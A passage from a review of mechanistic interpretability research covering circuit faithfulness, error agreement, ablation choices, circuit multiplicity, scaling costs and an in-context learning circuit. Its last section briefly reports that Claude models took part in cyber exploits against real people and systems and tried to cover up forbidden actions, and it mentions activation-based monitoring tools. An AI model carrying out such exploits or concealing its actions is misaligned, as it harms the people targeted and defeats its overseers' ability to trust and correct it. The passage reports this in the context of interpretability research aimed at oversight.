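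Yang and colleagues are less certain why the sixth finger has no effect. In the main text, they describe features for "6" that stronger hand features overshadow, but in the appendix they report finding no feature for six and suspect that the image encoder fails to convey the extra finger. Suppressing the features that link hands to five could test these explanations. If "6" then became the most likely answer, evidence of the extra finger must have reached the decoder. If no digit stood out, the encoder would be the more likely source of the error.

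Yang and colleagues also traced how Gemma processes a picture of the sum 1 + 2. The graph contains visual features for small numbers and for the result, 3, and later-layer features that respond to mathematical operations in general. In the main text, they suggest that Gemma does part of the sum with visual features, but in the appendix they attribute the operation to the later, more abstract ones. They acknowledge that it is hard to distinguish features that carry out a calculation from features that represent its result.

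These graphs are harder to read than graphs for text, because a feature that responds to a visual token may reflect any part of the picture, while one that responds to a word is easy to inspect. Yang and colleagues used maps of the image encoder's attention to identify the part, but the maps sometimes missed the relevant region. Their graphs also contain many nearly identical visual features, perhaps because the team trained each layer's transcoder separately.

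The work covers only one model, and the time each prompt takes limits how many anyone can examine. Computing a single graph takes 20 minutes on one high-end GPU, and collecting examples to interpret its roughly 1,000 features takes another 20 hours. People then have to group and label the features by hand, which also makes it hard to measure how accurate the graphs are.

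## Whether circuits reproduce a model's wrong answers

Most of the arithmetic circuits in earlier sections were found using prompts that the model answers correctly. Such a circuit can still explain a mistake, as consistency heads explain why small models miss a repeated error. But other components may cause the model's wrong answers. If a mistake comes from a head outside the circuit, ablating everything outside the circuit also removes the mistake, which makes the circuit more accurate than the model it is meant to explain.

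Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, measured how often this happens. They ran models and circuits on the same prompts and took the answer with the highest logit from a fixed list of candidates. They then calculated two figures:

correct agreement = share of the model's right answers that the circuit also gives

error agreement = share of the model's wrong answers that the circuit also gives

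Error agreement requires the circuit to give the same wrong answer as the model. If the model says that 226 – 68 is 148, a circuit that gives the correct answer, 158, doesn't match it, and neither does one that gives a different wrong answer, such as 168.

A circuit can score perfectly on average and still fail to reproduce most of the model's errors. Suppose a task has two possible answers, and the margin is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one.

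| Prompts | Model's margin | Circuit's margin | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 that the model gets right | +4.0 | +3.8 | Yes |
| 9 that it gets wrong | −1.0 | +1.0 | No |
| 1 that it gets wrong | −1.0 | −1.0 | Yes |

The model's average margin is (90 × 4.0 − 10 × 1.0) / 100 = 3.5. The circuit's average margin is also (90 × 3.8 + 9 × 1.0 − 1 × 1.0) / 100 = 3.5. If the empty model scores zero, the circuit's faithfulness is 1.00. Its correct agreement is 100%, but its error agreement is 10%.

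### Choosing between two names

In indirect object identification (IOI), a model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with Mary, the indirect object, rather than John, the subject. Kevin Wang and colleagues manually identified a circuit of 26 attention heads for this task in GPT-2 small, and it has become the most studied circuit in any language model.

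Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 prompts, and it chose the wrong name on 884. They also tested the handmade circuit and circuits from three automatic methods. ACDC removes edges one at a time and keeps those whose removal noticeably changes the output. EAP-IG is edge attribution patching with averaged gradients, and Edge Pruning learns a switch for each edge. The goal for all three was to match the model's full output probabilities, including those on prompts it gets wrong. The table gives the results under mean ablation.

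| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handmade | 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Guessing at random between the two names would match half of the model's errors. All four circuits match fewer than half, even the EAP-IG circuit, which keeps a fifth of the model's edges. The circuits therefore tend to give the right name where the model gives the wrong one, rather than just becoming unreliable on difficult prompts.

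### Docstrings and subtraction

One circuit reproduced a model's errors about as well as its right answers. The model, a small transformer with four attention layers and no MLPs, had to predict the next argument name in a Python function's documentation from 14 candidates. It got 3,536 of 10,000 prompts wrong. A 500-edge circuit found by EAP-IG matched 69.4% of these errors and 65.6% of the right answers. Guessing would match about 7%, so the circuit captures much of what leads to particular mistakes, although it fails to match about a third of the right answers.

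A small gap between correct agreement and error agreement can mean that both are low. When Zhang and colleagues switched from mean to counterfactual ablation for the handmade docstring circuit, the gap shrank from 41 to 8 percentage points. Error agreement rose only slightly, from 35.8% to 38.9%, while correct agreement fell from 77.1% to 47.2%.

The closest test to the sums in earlier sections uses subtraction problems from MIB, with numbers of up to two digits, in Llama 3.1 8B. Mueller and colleagues designed MIB to measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of a model's edges to all of them. They plot faithfulness against size and calculate two scores from the curve:

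- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. It rewards methods that find components that help with the task.
- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1. It penalises a circuit for doing better than the model as well as for doing worse, so zero is best.

The subtraction circuits have a CPR of 0.995 and a CMD of 0.004, which are nearly perfect scores. But both scores use the logit difference between the right answer and the answer to the counterfactual prompt. Suppose the model answers 41 − 17 with 34 instead of 24, and the counterfactual prompt is 80 − 12. The scores use the logits of 24 and 68, but not the logit of 34. A circuit could therefore have a CMD of zero without reproducing the model's wrong answers.

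Llama 3.1 8B makes too few mistakes on these problems for a precise measurement of error agreement. It got 56 of 1,000 test prompts wrong, so an error agreement of 50% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues left out addition because the model made only seven errors on it. They also left out models that split numbers into digits and so need more than one token for an answer. The best evidence that circuits fail to reproduce a model's errors therefore comes from tasks other than arithmetic.

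### Rare errors and close calls

Circuits may reproduce wrong answers less often than right ones partly because the model makes few errors on the prompts used to find the circuit. This can't be the only reason, because the gap also appeared where errors were common. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, Gemma 2 2B got 38% of those prompts wrong. A circuit with 1% of the model's edges matched 80.3% of the model's right answers on new questions and 54.4% of its wrong ones.

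When Zhang and colleagues gave IOI errors half of the total weight in the ACDC search, agreement with the model rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on its errors and fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on its correct answers. Errors make up only 0.9% of the IOI test prompts, so the change would gain about 240 matches per 100,000 prompts and lose about 7,600.

A second possible reason is that the model's top two answers tend to have similar logits when it makes an error. If they differ by only 0.2 logits, almost any ablation may change the model's answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore paired each error with a right answer that had a similar logit gap between the top two candidates.

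Comparing errors with equally close right answers explained the gap in some cases. For Llama 3.1 8B on ARC-Challenge, a circuit with 2% of the edges matched 80.0% of all right answers but only 46.7% of the paired ones. It matched 54.9% of the errors, so it reproduced them no worse than the paired right answers. For Gemma on the easier ARC questions, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained at several circuit sizes. In IOI, pairing made little difference for the handmade circuit, which matched 94.9% of the paired right answers and 14.8% of the errors, so closeness can't explain why it fails to reproduce the model's errors.

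Pairing leaves only 20 of the 56 subtraction errors, too few to tell whether close calls explain the mismatches there.

Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of agreement over a range of circuit sizes, along with the number of errors and the type of ablation. They also suggest separating errors that the circuit corrects from those it replaces with a different wrong answer when there are more than two candidates. If the circuit corrects an error, the cause probably lies outside the circuit, but a different wrong answer may only mean that the ablation disrupted the calculation.

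### Restoring the missing heads

To find out why the handmade circuit was missing IOI errors that the model makes, Zhang and colleagues added parts to it. The circuit keeps each head only at particular token positions, so they searched 3,574 other combinations of head and position for additions that made the circuit repeat the model's errors. The search penalized losing right answers and enlarging the circuit. It selected 63 additions, which more than tripled the circuit's size.

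On 26,000 new prompts, the larger circuit matched 75.1% of the model's 225 wrong answers, up from 14.2% for the smaller circuit, a gain of 137 answers. Its agreement with the model's right answers fell by 0.41 points, from 99.34% to 98.93%, a loss of 106 answers. On another 5,200 prompts, agreement on right answers fell by 0.85 points, more than the half-point limit the researchers had set.

Two controls show that the search found something specific to these errors. Random additions with the same structure brought error agreement to between 17% and 41%. Raising the logit of the repeated name on every prompt, by an amount that caused the same loss of correct agreement, brought error agreement to only 20.4%.

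Zhang and colleagues then traced how the added heads change the answer. For the prompt "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", GPT-2 small wrongly rates Courtney as more likely than Sara. The handmade circuit contains heads that suppress later heads' copying of the repeated name. The added heads bring in information about the object, here the bone, which changes the suppressing signal. When the researchers patched only this changed signal into the handmade circuit, the circuit gave the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts.

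Replacing the information from words such as "bone" with information from "snack" restored the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. Repeating the test with the discouraging heads' outputs kept fixed eliminated 68 of those corrections. So the object affects the answer partly through those heads, though the experiment doesn't show which property of a bone matters.

A second route passes through five heads in the first layer, which change how the model represents the right name. Patching in this change alone reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

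The result identifies a cause of particular wrong answers, and removing that cause corrects many of them. This makes it more specific than the heuristic account of arithmetic errors, which finds slightly weaker support for the right answer on average. But the result covers one circuit and one task, and the larger circuit still misses a quarter of the errors.

### How the ablation changes the score

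Error agreement also depends on how researchers remove the rest of the model. Switching from mean ablation to counterfactual ablation raised the handmade IOI circuit's error agreement from 15.2% to 40.6% but lowered its correct agreement from 99.5% to 91.2%.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, had already found this kind of sensitivity in average faithfulness. The original IOI study reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of whole heads, the score rose, and its median was well above 100% when they used the token positions that the circuit specifies. Ignoring those positions lowered the score, as did switching from mean to counterfactual ablation.

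Scores also varied widely between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. This can happen when the model barely prefers one name over the other. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score is 20,000%. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts, and explaining a particular error requires a circuit that is faithful on the prompt that produced it.

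The choice of ablation can change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program, which computes the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. One edge carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every prompt. Counterfactual ablation leaves that information intact, so the edge appears unnecessary, but zero ablation destroys it, so the edge appears essential. Both results are correct because the circuit has to supply the position information only under zero ablation.

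Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a similar contrast in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. On two-option questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%. Replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The neurons supply something the model needs on all these questions, but there is no sign that they carry information about a specific capital such as Paris.

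### Testing circuits against random ones

A circuit's score means more when there is something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, devised three strict statistical tests:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the model are about equally likely to get the higher score.
- Independence: after the circuit is gone, the remaining model's score has no relation to the full model's.
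- Minimality: every edge in the circuit matters more than a randomly added one.

Two circuits in transformers with known programs passed all three tests. The IOI circuit passed none. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of its edges, and about half the edges of the circuit that completes years in GPT-2 small, with little effect. Yet both circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, so they do capture something important about the task.

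The equivalence test would be unlikely to detect a circuit's failure to reproduce the model's errors. It allows the circuit to score higher than the model on 40% to 60% of prompts. GPT-2 small gets 0.9% of IOI prompts wrong, so a circuit that corrected every mistake would hardly change the result.

MIB has a track for finding the variables a model computes with, but it discards prompts that the model gets wrong. Mueller and colleagues suggest extending the track to explain failures.

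### Several circuits for one behaviour

If several circuits fit a model's right answers, a high score for one doesn't show that the model uses it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this in networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It contained 85 circuits that performed the task perfectly, and each had 536 valid interpretations on average. An interpretation assigns a logical operation to each neuron.

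Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found different circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2. They searched for circuits that work when all edges outside the circuit are set to zero, and penalised each new circuit for reusing edges from earlier ones. Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both chose the right name every time. These two shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either circuit.

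This shows that the task doesn't determine a unique circuit, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-2 contains two separate mechanisms. Removing the first circuit from the model leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%. Either the 96 shared edges matter far out of proportion to their number, or the rest of the model interferes with the second circuit. Chen and colleagues also found three edges that by themselves produce the right name 86.7% of the time. When they excluded those edges, the search no longer found a good circuit for the whole task, but it found good ones for each order of the names separately.

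Errors could help researchers choose between such circuits. The full model scored 100% on Chen and colleagues' prompts, so it made no errors for the two circuits to reproduce. If one circuit reproduced most of GPT-2's errors on other prompts and the other reproduced few, that would be a reason to prefer the first.

Circuits with different edges may also be versions of the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) varied only how common the tokens were and found 75 circuits in five Pythia models for copying a token from earlier in a sequence. The circuits had different edges but worked about equally well on common and rare tokens, and in all but the smallest model a shared core kept at least 99% of their performance. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable.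 The two results are compatible because changing the method can alter a circuit more than changing how common the tokens are.

Some of the variation comes from limited data. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeated circuit searches on 100 random resamples of the same prompts. Averaged over three models and three tasks, two circuits shared 56% of the edges found in either one. They tentatively suggest requiring an average overlap of at least 80% before calling a circuit stable. More data might reduce this instability, but it wouldn't remove the ambiguity in the XOR network, where the researchers had already checked every possible circuit.

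A wrong answer may be even less likely than a right one to have a single explanation. Yavuz gave three small models two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from the first-step question often made a model rank "France" above "Paris". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of those neurons. Two subsets with no neurons in common could each cause the mistake alone for 13 of the 15 questions where the model's confidence in its answer had been low, but for only 4 of the 13 where it had been high. Yavuz chose the cutoff between low and high confidence after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs confirmation.

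If natural errors behave the same way, the 63 additions to the IOI circuit may be only one of several sets that could produce the same wrong names. Repeating the search without those 63 would test this.

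## From short sums to long and varied behaviour

Most circuits in earlier sections complete a prompt of fixed wording with a one-token answer. Ordinary uses of a language model can go beyond this in four ways, and each removes something the experiments rely on.

| How the task grows | What short sums provide | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New formats, such as a word problem | The second number is always at the same position | Positions no longer match, so researchers can't copy or average activations position by position |
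| Longer outputs | One comparison of logits covers the whole answer | Each token the model writes becomes input for the next, so one patch can change all the text after it |
| More varied inputs | A counterfactual prompt differs only in its numbers | Many questions have no close counterpart with a different right answer |
| Larger models | Researchers can test and label the important neurons | There are more components to test, and more of them to label |

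### The same sum in symbols, words and code

Naganna and colleagues tested the first kind of growth in Llama 3 8B and two smaller models, Llama 3.2 3B and 1B. They wrote each calculation as a bare arithmetic expression, a word problem and a line of Python. The format greatly affected how often the models multiplied correctly.

| Model | Bare sum | Word problem | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.0% | 48.2% | 73.3% |
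| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.0% | 49.0% | 90.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.4% | 65.3% | 96.9% |

The researchers ranked the neurons in the later layers separately for each format and compared the three rankings. In Llama 3 8B, the overlap was greatest when they kept the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and fell as they added more. The most important neurons therefore tend to serve all three formats, while lower-ranked ones are more specific to one.

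Next, they kept only the shared neurons and set the others in those layers to their average activations. For addition and subtraction, keeping 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer brought faithfulness close to the full model's, and random sets of the same size did worse. Removing the shared neurons quickly damaged performance in every format.

This is good evidence that the last stage of the calculation carries over. It is much weaker evidence about how the model reads the problem, because the attention heads and the first 16 layers, which have to identify "Jane gives away 68 of her 226 apples" as a subtraction, ran normally throughout. Naganna and colleagues cite earlier work by Mamidanna and colleagues, who found a small set of attention connections that carries the numbers in bare sums but fails on word problems and code.

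The shared neurons also behave somewhat differently in each format, and fewer than a third kept exactly the same heuristic labels in all three. When the researchers copied activations from successful code prompts to repair failed divisions, copying larger sets of neurons worked less well, perhaps because those sets included neurons with code-specific activations.

### Addition with variables in a toy model

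A much smaller network shows how this kind of reuse could be fully explained. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a transformer with two attention layers and a single MLP to add numbers given directly or through variables. A prompt might set b to 47 and f to 6, then ask for b + f. The model gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 59, so its answer to 47 + 19 is 7.

The network handles variables in three steps:

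1. In the first layer, the position of each assigned number attends to the variable just before it, so the position of 47 now also carries "b". The equals sign attends to the two terms of the sum and picks up "b" and "f".
2. In the second layer, the equals sign attends to the numbers whose variables match, 47 and 6.
3. The MLP receives nearly the same vector as it would for a typed "47 + 6", and adds the numbers using waves like those in the helix account.

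To test the last step, Exoo and colleagues bypassed the attention patterns and fed the MLP only the contributions of the two numbers. The MLP gave the right answer for 99.94% of all pairs.

The training data left out about 30% of the 3,481 possible pairs in every form, and never put the variables a or b first in a sum. The network still got 99.4% of the omitted pairs and 99.6% of the new orderings right. It generalised this well only when training covered at least a quarter of the pairs and included roughly one sum with two variables for every five with none.

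The shared neurons in Llama 3 8B resemble this MLP in doing the same calculation regardless of how the numbers reach them. The Llama study has no equivalent of the first two steps. Those steps were easy to find in the toy network because it had one attention head per layer and every prompt had 16 tokens. The toy network's developers also analysed only one training run in detail.

### What it costs to test every neuron

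Llama 3 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, or 458,752 in total. Patching each one separately at every position of a four-token sum, over 100 prompts, would take

458,752 neurons × 4 positions × 100 prompts = 183,500,800 runs

At 1,000 runs a second, that would take 51 hours for one operation. Attribution patching with a single gradient needs two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt, for a total of 300 passes. Averaging the gradient over five blended inputs raises the total to about 1,100.

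Naganna and colleagues combined the two methods. They used attribution patching to choose 2,000 candidate neurons per layer, then patched each candidate at the last position. Over 16 layers and 100 prompts, this takes 3.2 million real patches for each operation and format. Patching every neuron in those layers would take 22.9 million.

Neither number includes combinations of neurons. The model's neurons form about 105 billion pairs, and patching one neuron at a time can miss neurons that substitute for each other.

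Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, avoid both patches and gradients when they search for a circuit. Their method, CircuitLasso, records a model's activations in one ordinary run per prompt. It then predicts each component's activation as a weighted sum of the activations of earlier components, choosing the weights that minimise

(actual activations − predicted activations)² + λ × (sum of the weights' absolute values)

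The second term pushes most weights to exactly zero, and the remaining ones become the circuit's edges. A larger λ gives a smaller circuit.

Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on 17 tasks from InterpBench, a set of small transformers with known circuits. On average, its circuits had 3.16 missing or extra edges and took 16.3 seconds to find. Edge attribution patching with averaged gradients had 2.98 such errors and took 49.1 seconds.

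The disadvantage is that two components can rise and fall together without either affecting the other. In GPT-2 small, CircuitLasso connected a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues think this link is spurious and comes from words that often occur together in the data. A circuit found this way must still be tested with patching to confirm that its edges matter.

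### Why the labour of interpretation remains

A faster search finds components sooner, but someone still has to work out what they do. Yin and colleagues' largest speed gain came on the task of stopping a classifier from using gender to guess people's professions. On Gemma 2 9B, CircuitLasso took 107 seconds and SHIFT, a method based on interventions, took 908. Neither figure includes the time a person spent deciding which features related to gender.

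If that person needed two minutes for each selected feature, the whole job would take about 120 minutes with CircuitLasso, which selected 59 features, and 157 minutes with SHIFT, which selected 71. The total time falls by less than a quarter, even though the search is more than eight times faster.

The human part of circuit analysis is unusually easy for arithmetic, because researchers can plot a neuron's response to every pair of numbers. With ordinary text, they have to guess from examples what a component responds to, predict what it will do on new examples, and test the prediction.

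AI agents can now do some of this work. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study by the interpretability company Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had agents experiment on neurons in the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and describe them in plain language. A second model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. The agents could also use a description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

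These results are impressive for automatic labels, although telling relevant passages from random ones is a fairly easy test. If a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the predictions are wrong for 5% of the passages where it fires strongly and 5% of those where it doesn't, they will produce more than 50 false alarms for every correct detection.

In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. Good descriptions of single neurons would save much of the labour, but they would not explain how thousands of small effects combine into one answer. The same problem remained after researchers had labelled the arithmetic neurons.

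### Answers longer than one token

A researcher can compare the logits of 158 and 148 after the prompt "226 – 68 =". If a word problem uses the same numbers, a model might begin its answer "She has 158 apples left" or "226 minus 68 is 158". Both are right, but they start with different tokens, so comparing logits at the first position doesn't test the arithmetic. A patch that changes the first word may also change the rest of the answer, so that positions in the two runs no longer match. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the text up to a certain point and studying only the next token, but each experiment then covers only one step.

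Long answers are much harder to analyse. Suppose someone asks a model about bounded linear operators, which are roughly the infinite-dimensional counterpart of matrices. They want to know whether every such operator on a certain standard kind of infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller closed subspace, other than zero alone, into itself. The model answers with a proof.

Patching every neuron at every position in a 3,000-token proof would take about 1.4 billion runs, even in a model as small as Llama 3 8B. The finished proof may also leave out most of the search that led to it.

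Choosing a counterfactual prompt would be harder still. In a sum, one can change a number, but changing "infinite-dimensional" to "finite-dimensional" here would turn the question into a textbook exercise, because every square matrix with complex entries has an eigenvector, and the line through that vector is the required part of the space. Almost everything the model does would probably change, so patching between the two prompts would not isolate the idea behind the proof.

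Mathematicians could check the steps of such a proof themselves, so they wouldn't need a circuit to trust it. A circuit would instead explain how the model found the argument, but no circuit analysis so far comes close to doing that. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for this difference between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they do it.

### A circuit for learning from examples

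Researchers have made more progress with varied inputs when the output is short. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies how models learn a task from examples in the prompt. In one task, the prompt labels "The soup was cold and the waiter rude" as "bar" and "A gorgeous evening with old friends" as "foo". After several examples, the model has to label a new sentence. It can't have memorised what "foo" means here, so it has to learn the meaning from the prompt.

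In Qwen3 4B, the circuit works roughly as follows:

1. About twenty attention heads in the middle layers copy the class of each example sentence, such as good or bad, to the position of its label.
2. At the end of the prompt, two heads write the class of the new sentence.
3. About ninety "reader" heads compare that class with the classes stored at the labels, and copy the labels that match.
4. A separate signal shows whether any label has appeared twice. Without it, the readers put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt and copy no useful label.
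5. About two dozen "brake" heads push against the most recent label, which the readers would otherwise favour.

To handle the varied wording, Gao and Gao changed one sentence at a time and kept the prompt's length the same. They measured the effect on the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats. An increase of one nat multiplies the odds of the right label over the wrong one by about 2.7. Replacing an example sentence with one of the opposite class shifted the margin by 2.87 nats, while replacing it with a different sentence of the same class shifted it by only 0.08 nats. The circuit therefore responds to the sentence's class and hardly at all to its wording.

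No single head is essential. Removing any one lowered the margin by at most 0.14 nats, while removing twenty readers together lowered it by 0.74. Removing twenty random heads from the same layers had almost no effect.

The same types of head appear in models from three developers, but their positions and numbers differ. In one test, researchers replaced one example sentence in a prompt with a sentence of the opposite class, then copied only the outputs of twenty readers from the altered prompt. The last row of the table shows how much of the change in the answer remained.

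| | Qwen3 4B | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads in the model | 1,152 | 576 | 672 |
| Heads in the final circuit | 189 | 122 | 163 |
| Effect carried by twenty readers | 57–60% | 105–117% | 45–54% |

Gao and Gao also found readers, brakes and the repeat signal in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. This helps to explain a known difference between small and large models. When the examples label animals as "food" and food as "animal", small models tend to follow the words' usual meanings and large ones tend to follow the examples. The margin in favour of the examples rose from −0.03 nats in the smallest model to 1.05 in the largest, and the combined effect of the heads that hold back the usual meanings rose from 1.7 to 4.0 nats. This is a correlation across only four models from one family.

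### What the in-context learning circuit leaves out

An early version of the Qwen3 4B circuit, with 79 heads, kept about 60% of the full model's margin. After Gao and Gao added 110 more heads, the circuit's margin exceeded the full model's by 0.89 nats with one set of made-up labels and by 1.26 nats with another. The full model's margins were about 0.55 and 1.14 nats, so the circuit's were more than twice as large.

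They call the circuit complete in the layers where the mechanism operates. It contains enough heads to choose the label there, but since it outperforms the model by this much, it is missing something that lowers the model's performance. They attribute the difference to brake heads outside the circuit. Such a circuit would probably correct many of the model's mistakes, as the circuits with low error agreement did.

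The test also replaced heads only at the last position. The whole model ran as usual at every other position, including those where the examples are stored. The test therefore confirms how the model reads the stored labels, while the evidence for how it stores them comes from separate patching experiments.

Several connections also remain unexplained. Sixteen heads that detect repeated labels account for about half of the repeat signal, and Gao and Gao don't know where the other half comes from. Only a quarter to a third of the signal's effect on the answer passes through the part of the readers they identified. When the labels are ordinary words such as "animal" and "food", nearly half of the margin comes from the words' meanings and lies outside the circuit.

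A test on longer prompts also failed. Gao and Gao fitted a formula for how much attention each reader head gives to matching labels, using prompts with 12 examples. With 18 examples, the formula predicted too much attention for over 90% of the heads. Each head gives a roughly fixed total amount of attention to matching labels, and extra examples only divide it further. The formula fitted the shorter prompts well despite missing this, so even a modest increase in length can expose a mistake in an account of how a model works.

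The circuit handles text far more varied than a sum, but its output is still one of two single-token labels. Gao and Gao exclude instruction following, long-form tasks and choices among many classes.

### Whether attention design matters more than size

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that whether circuits spread out depends more on the design of the attention heads than on the number of weights. This matters because circuit analysis would become less useful with each new generation if circuits always spread out as models grew. In the standard design, each head has its own keys, which determine where it attends, and its own values, which contain the information it copies. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory.

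Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use the standard design, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use the grouped one. The models ranged from 160 million to about 7 billion weights. The table shows how many heads Venkatesh had to remove, starting with the most important, to cut a model's performance by 80%.

| Task | Pythia | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which of two names completes a sentence | 2–5 | 1 |
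| Copying what followed an earlier token (excluding the smallest Pythia, which can't do it) | 22–28 | 2–6 |
| Recalling facts that all models in the family know | 50–135 | 1 |

The number of weights doesn't predict these results well. The largest Qwen2.5 model needs fewer removals than a Pythia model a fifth of its size. But the two families also differ in training data, tokeniser and training method, as Venkatesh acknowledges, so the comparison can't show that attention design is the cause. Testing this would require two models trained in the same way with different attention designs. The figures for the smallest Qwen2.5 model are inconsistent, with both one and eight removals given for factual recall.

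Another problem is that the most important head for both names and facts in the two larger Qwen2.5 models is in the first layer. A head that early may prepare text for everything the model does. Removing it would then ruin both tasks without revealing much about how the model does either. Venkatesh's control removed a random head from the middle layers, which doesn't test this.

All three models in Gao and Gao's main experiments use grouped-query attention, but Qwen3 4B has about ninety readers, none of them dominant. In the Qwen3 family, the strongest reader's share of the margin fell from 22% in the smallest model to 15% in the largest. However, when Gao and Gao patched the shared values in Qwen3 4B instead of individual heads, 3 of 72 groups accounted for about half of the effect of swapping the labels. Grouped attention may therefore concentrate the information that heads copy without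 reducing the number of heads that copy it, in which case a circuit's apparent size depends on whether a researcher counts groups or heads.

### Training models to be sparse

Another strategy is to train models whose circuits are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained small transformers in which most weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. They could then trace circuits connection by connection for simple Python tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. Barez and colleagues class this approach as interpretability by design.

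Sparser models have more readable circuits but are less capable at a given size. The OpenAI researchers found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits understandable. A circuit in a sparse model also doesn't automatically explain how an ordinary model does the same task, although the researchers had some early results in linking the two.

Ordinary models may already use fewer neurons on each run than their weights suggest. When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. That would leave far fewer neurons to examine on any one prompt. But different neurons matter for different prompts, so a varied task could still require labelling a very large number of them.

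### Two laboratories change their priorities

The Anthropic team that traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku no longer puts most of its effort into complete explanations. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team now favours work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while problems that require some understanding of a model's internal state have become more urgent. Claude models have taken part in cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up forbidden actions. To investigate such cases, the team must know what influenced the model's decision, which may not be clear from its outputs. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

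Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). It moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where it can measure whether a method helps. The team recommends starting with the simplest tools and using more complex methods only when those fail. The simple tools include prompting, probing, reading a model's written reasoning, and steering, which adds a chosen vector to the model's activations.

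Such tools can be useful without explaining a whole computation. The Jacobian lens, for example, translates the vector at an intermediate layer into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts each layer's activations into clusters, fits a separate translation to each, and mostly discards the clusters that translate poorly. In preliminary tests, it found the intermediate results of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original did. Anthropic already uses tools that turn internal activity into text as a basis for monitoring its models, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

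The two announcements show where these teams expect faster results, but they don't show that circuit analysis can't explain longer behaviour. The coarser tools also don't explain how a model computes its answer, which circuit analysis was meant to do. A lens might show that a model represents 158 before it writes anything, but not how it got 158. Researchers still need interventions to find that out, although a good lens reading could tell them which layers and positions to patch first.
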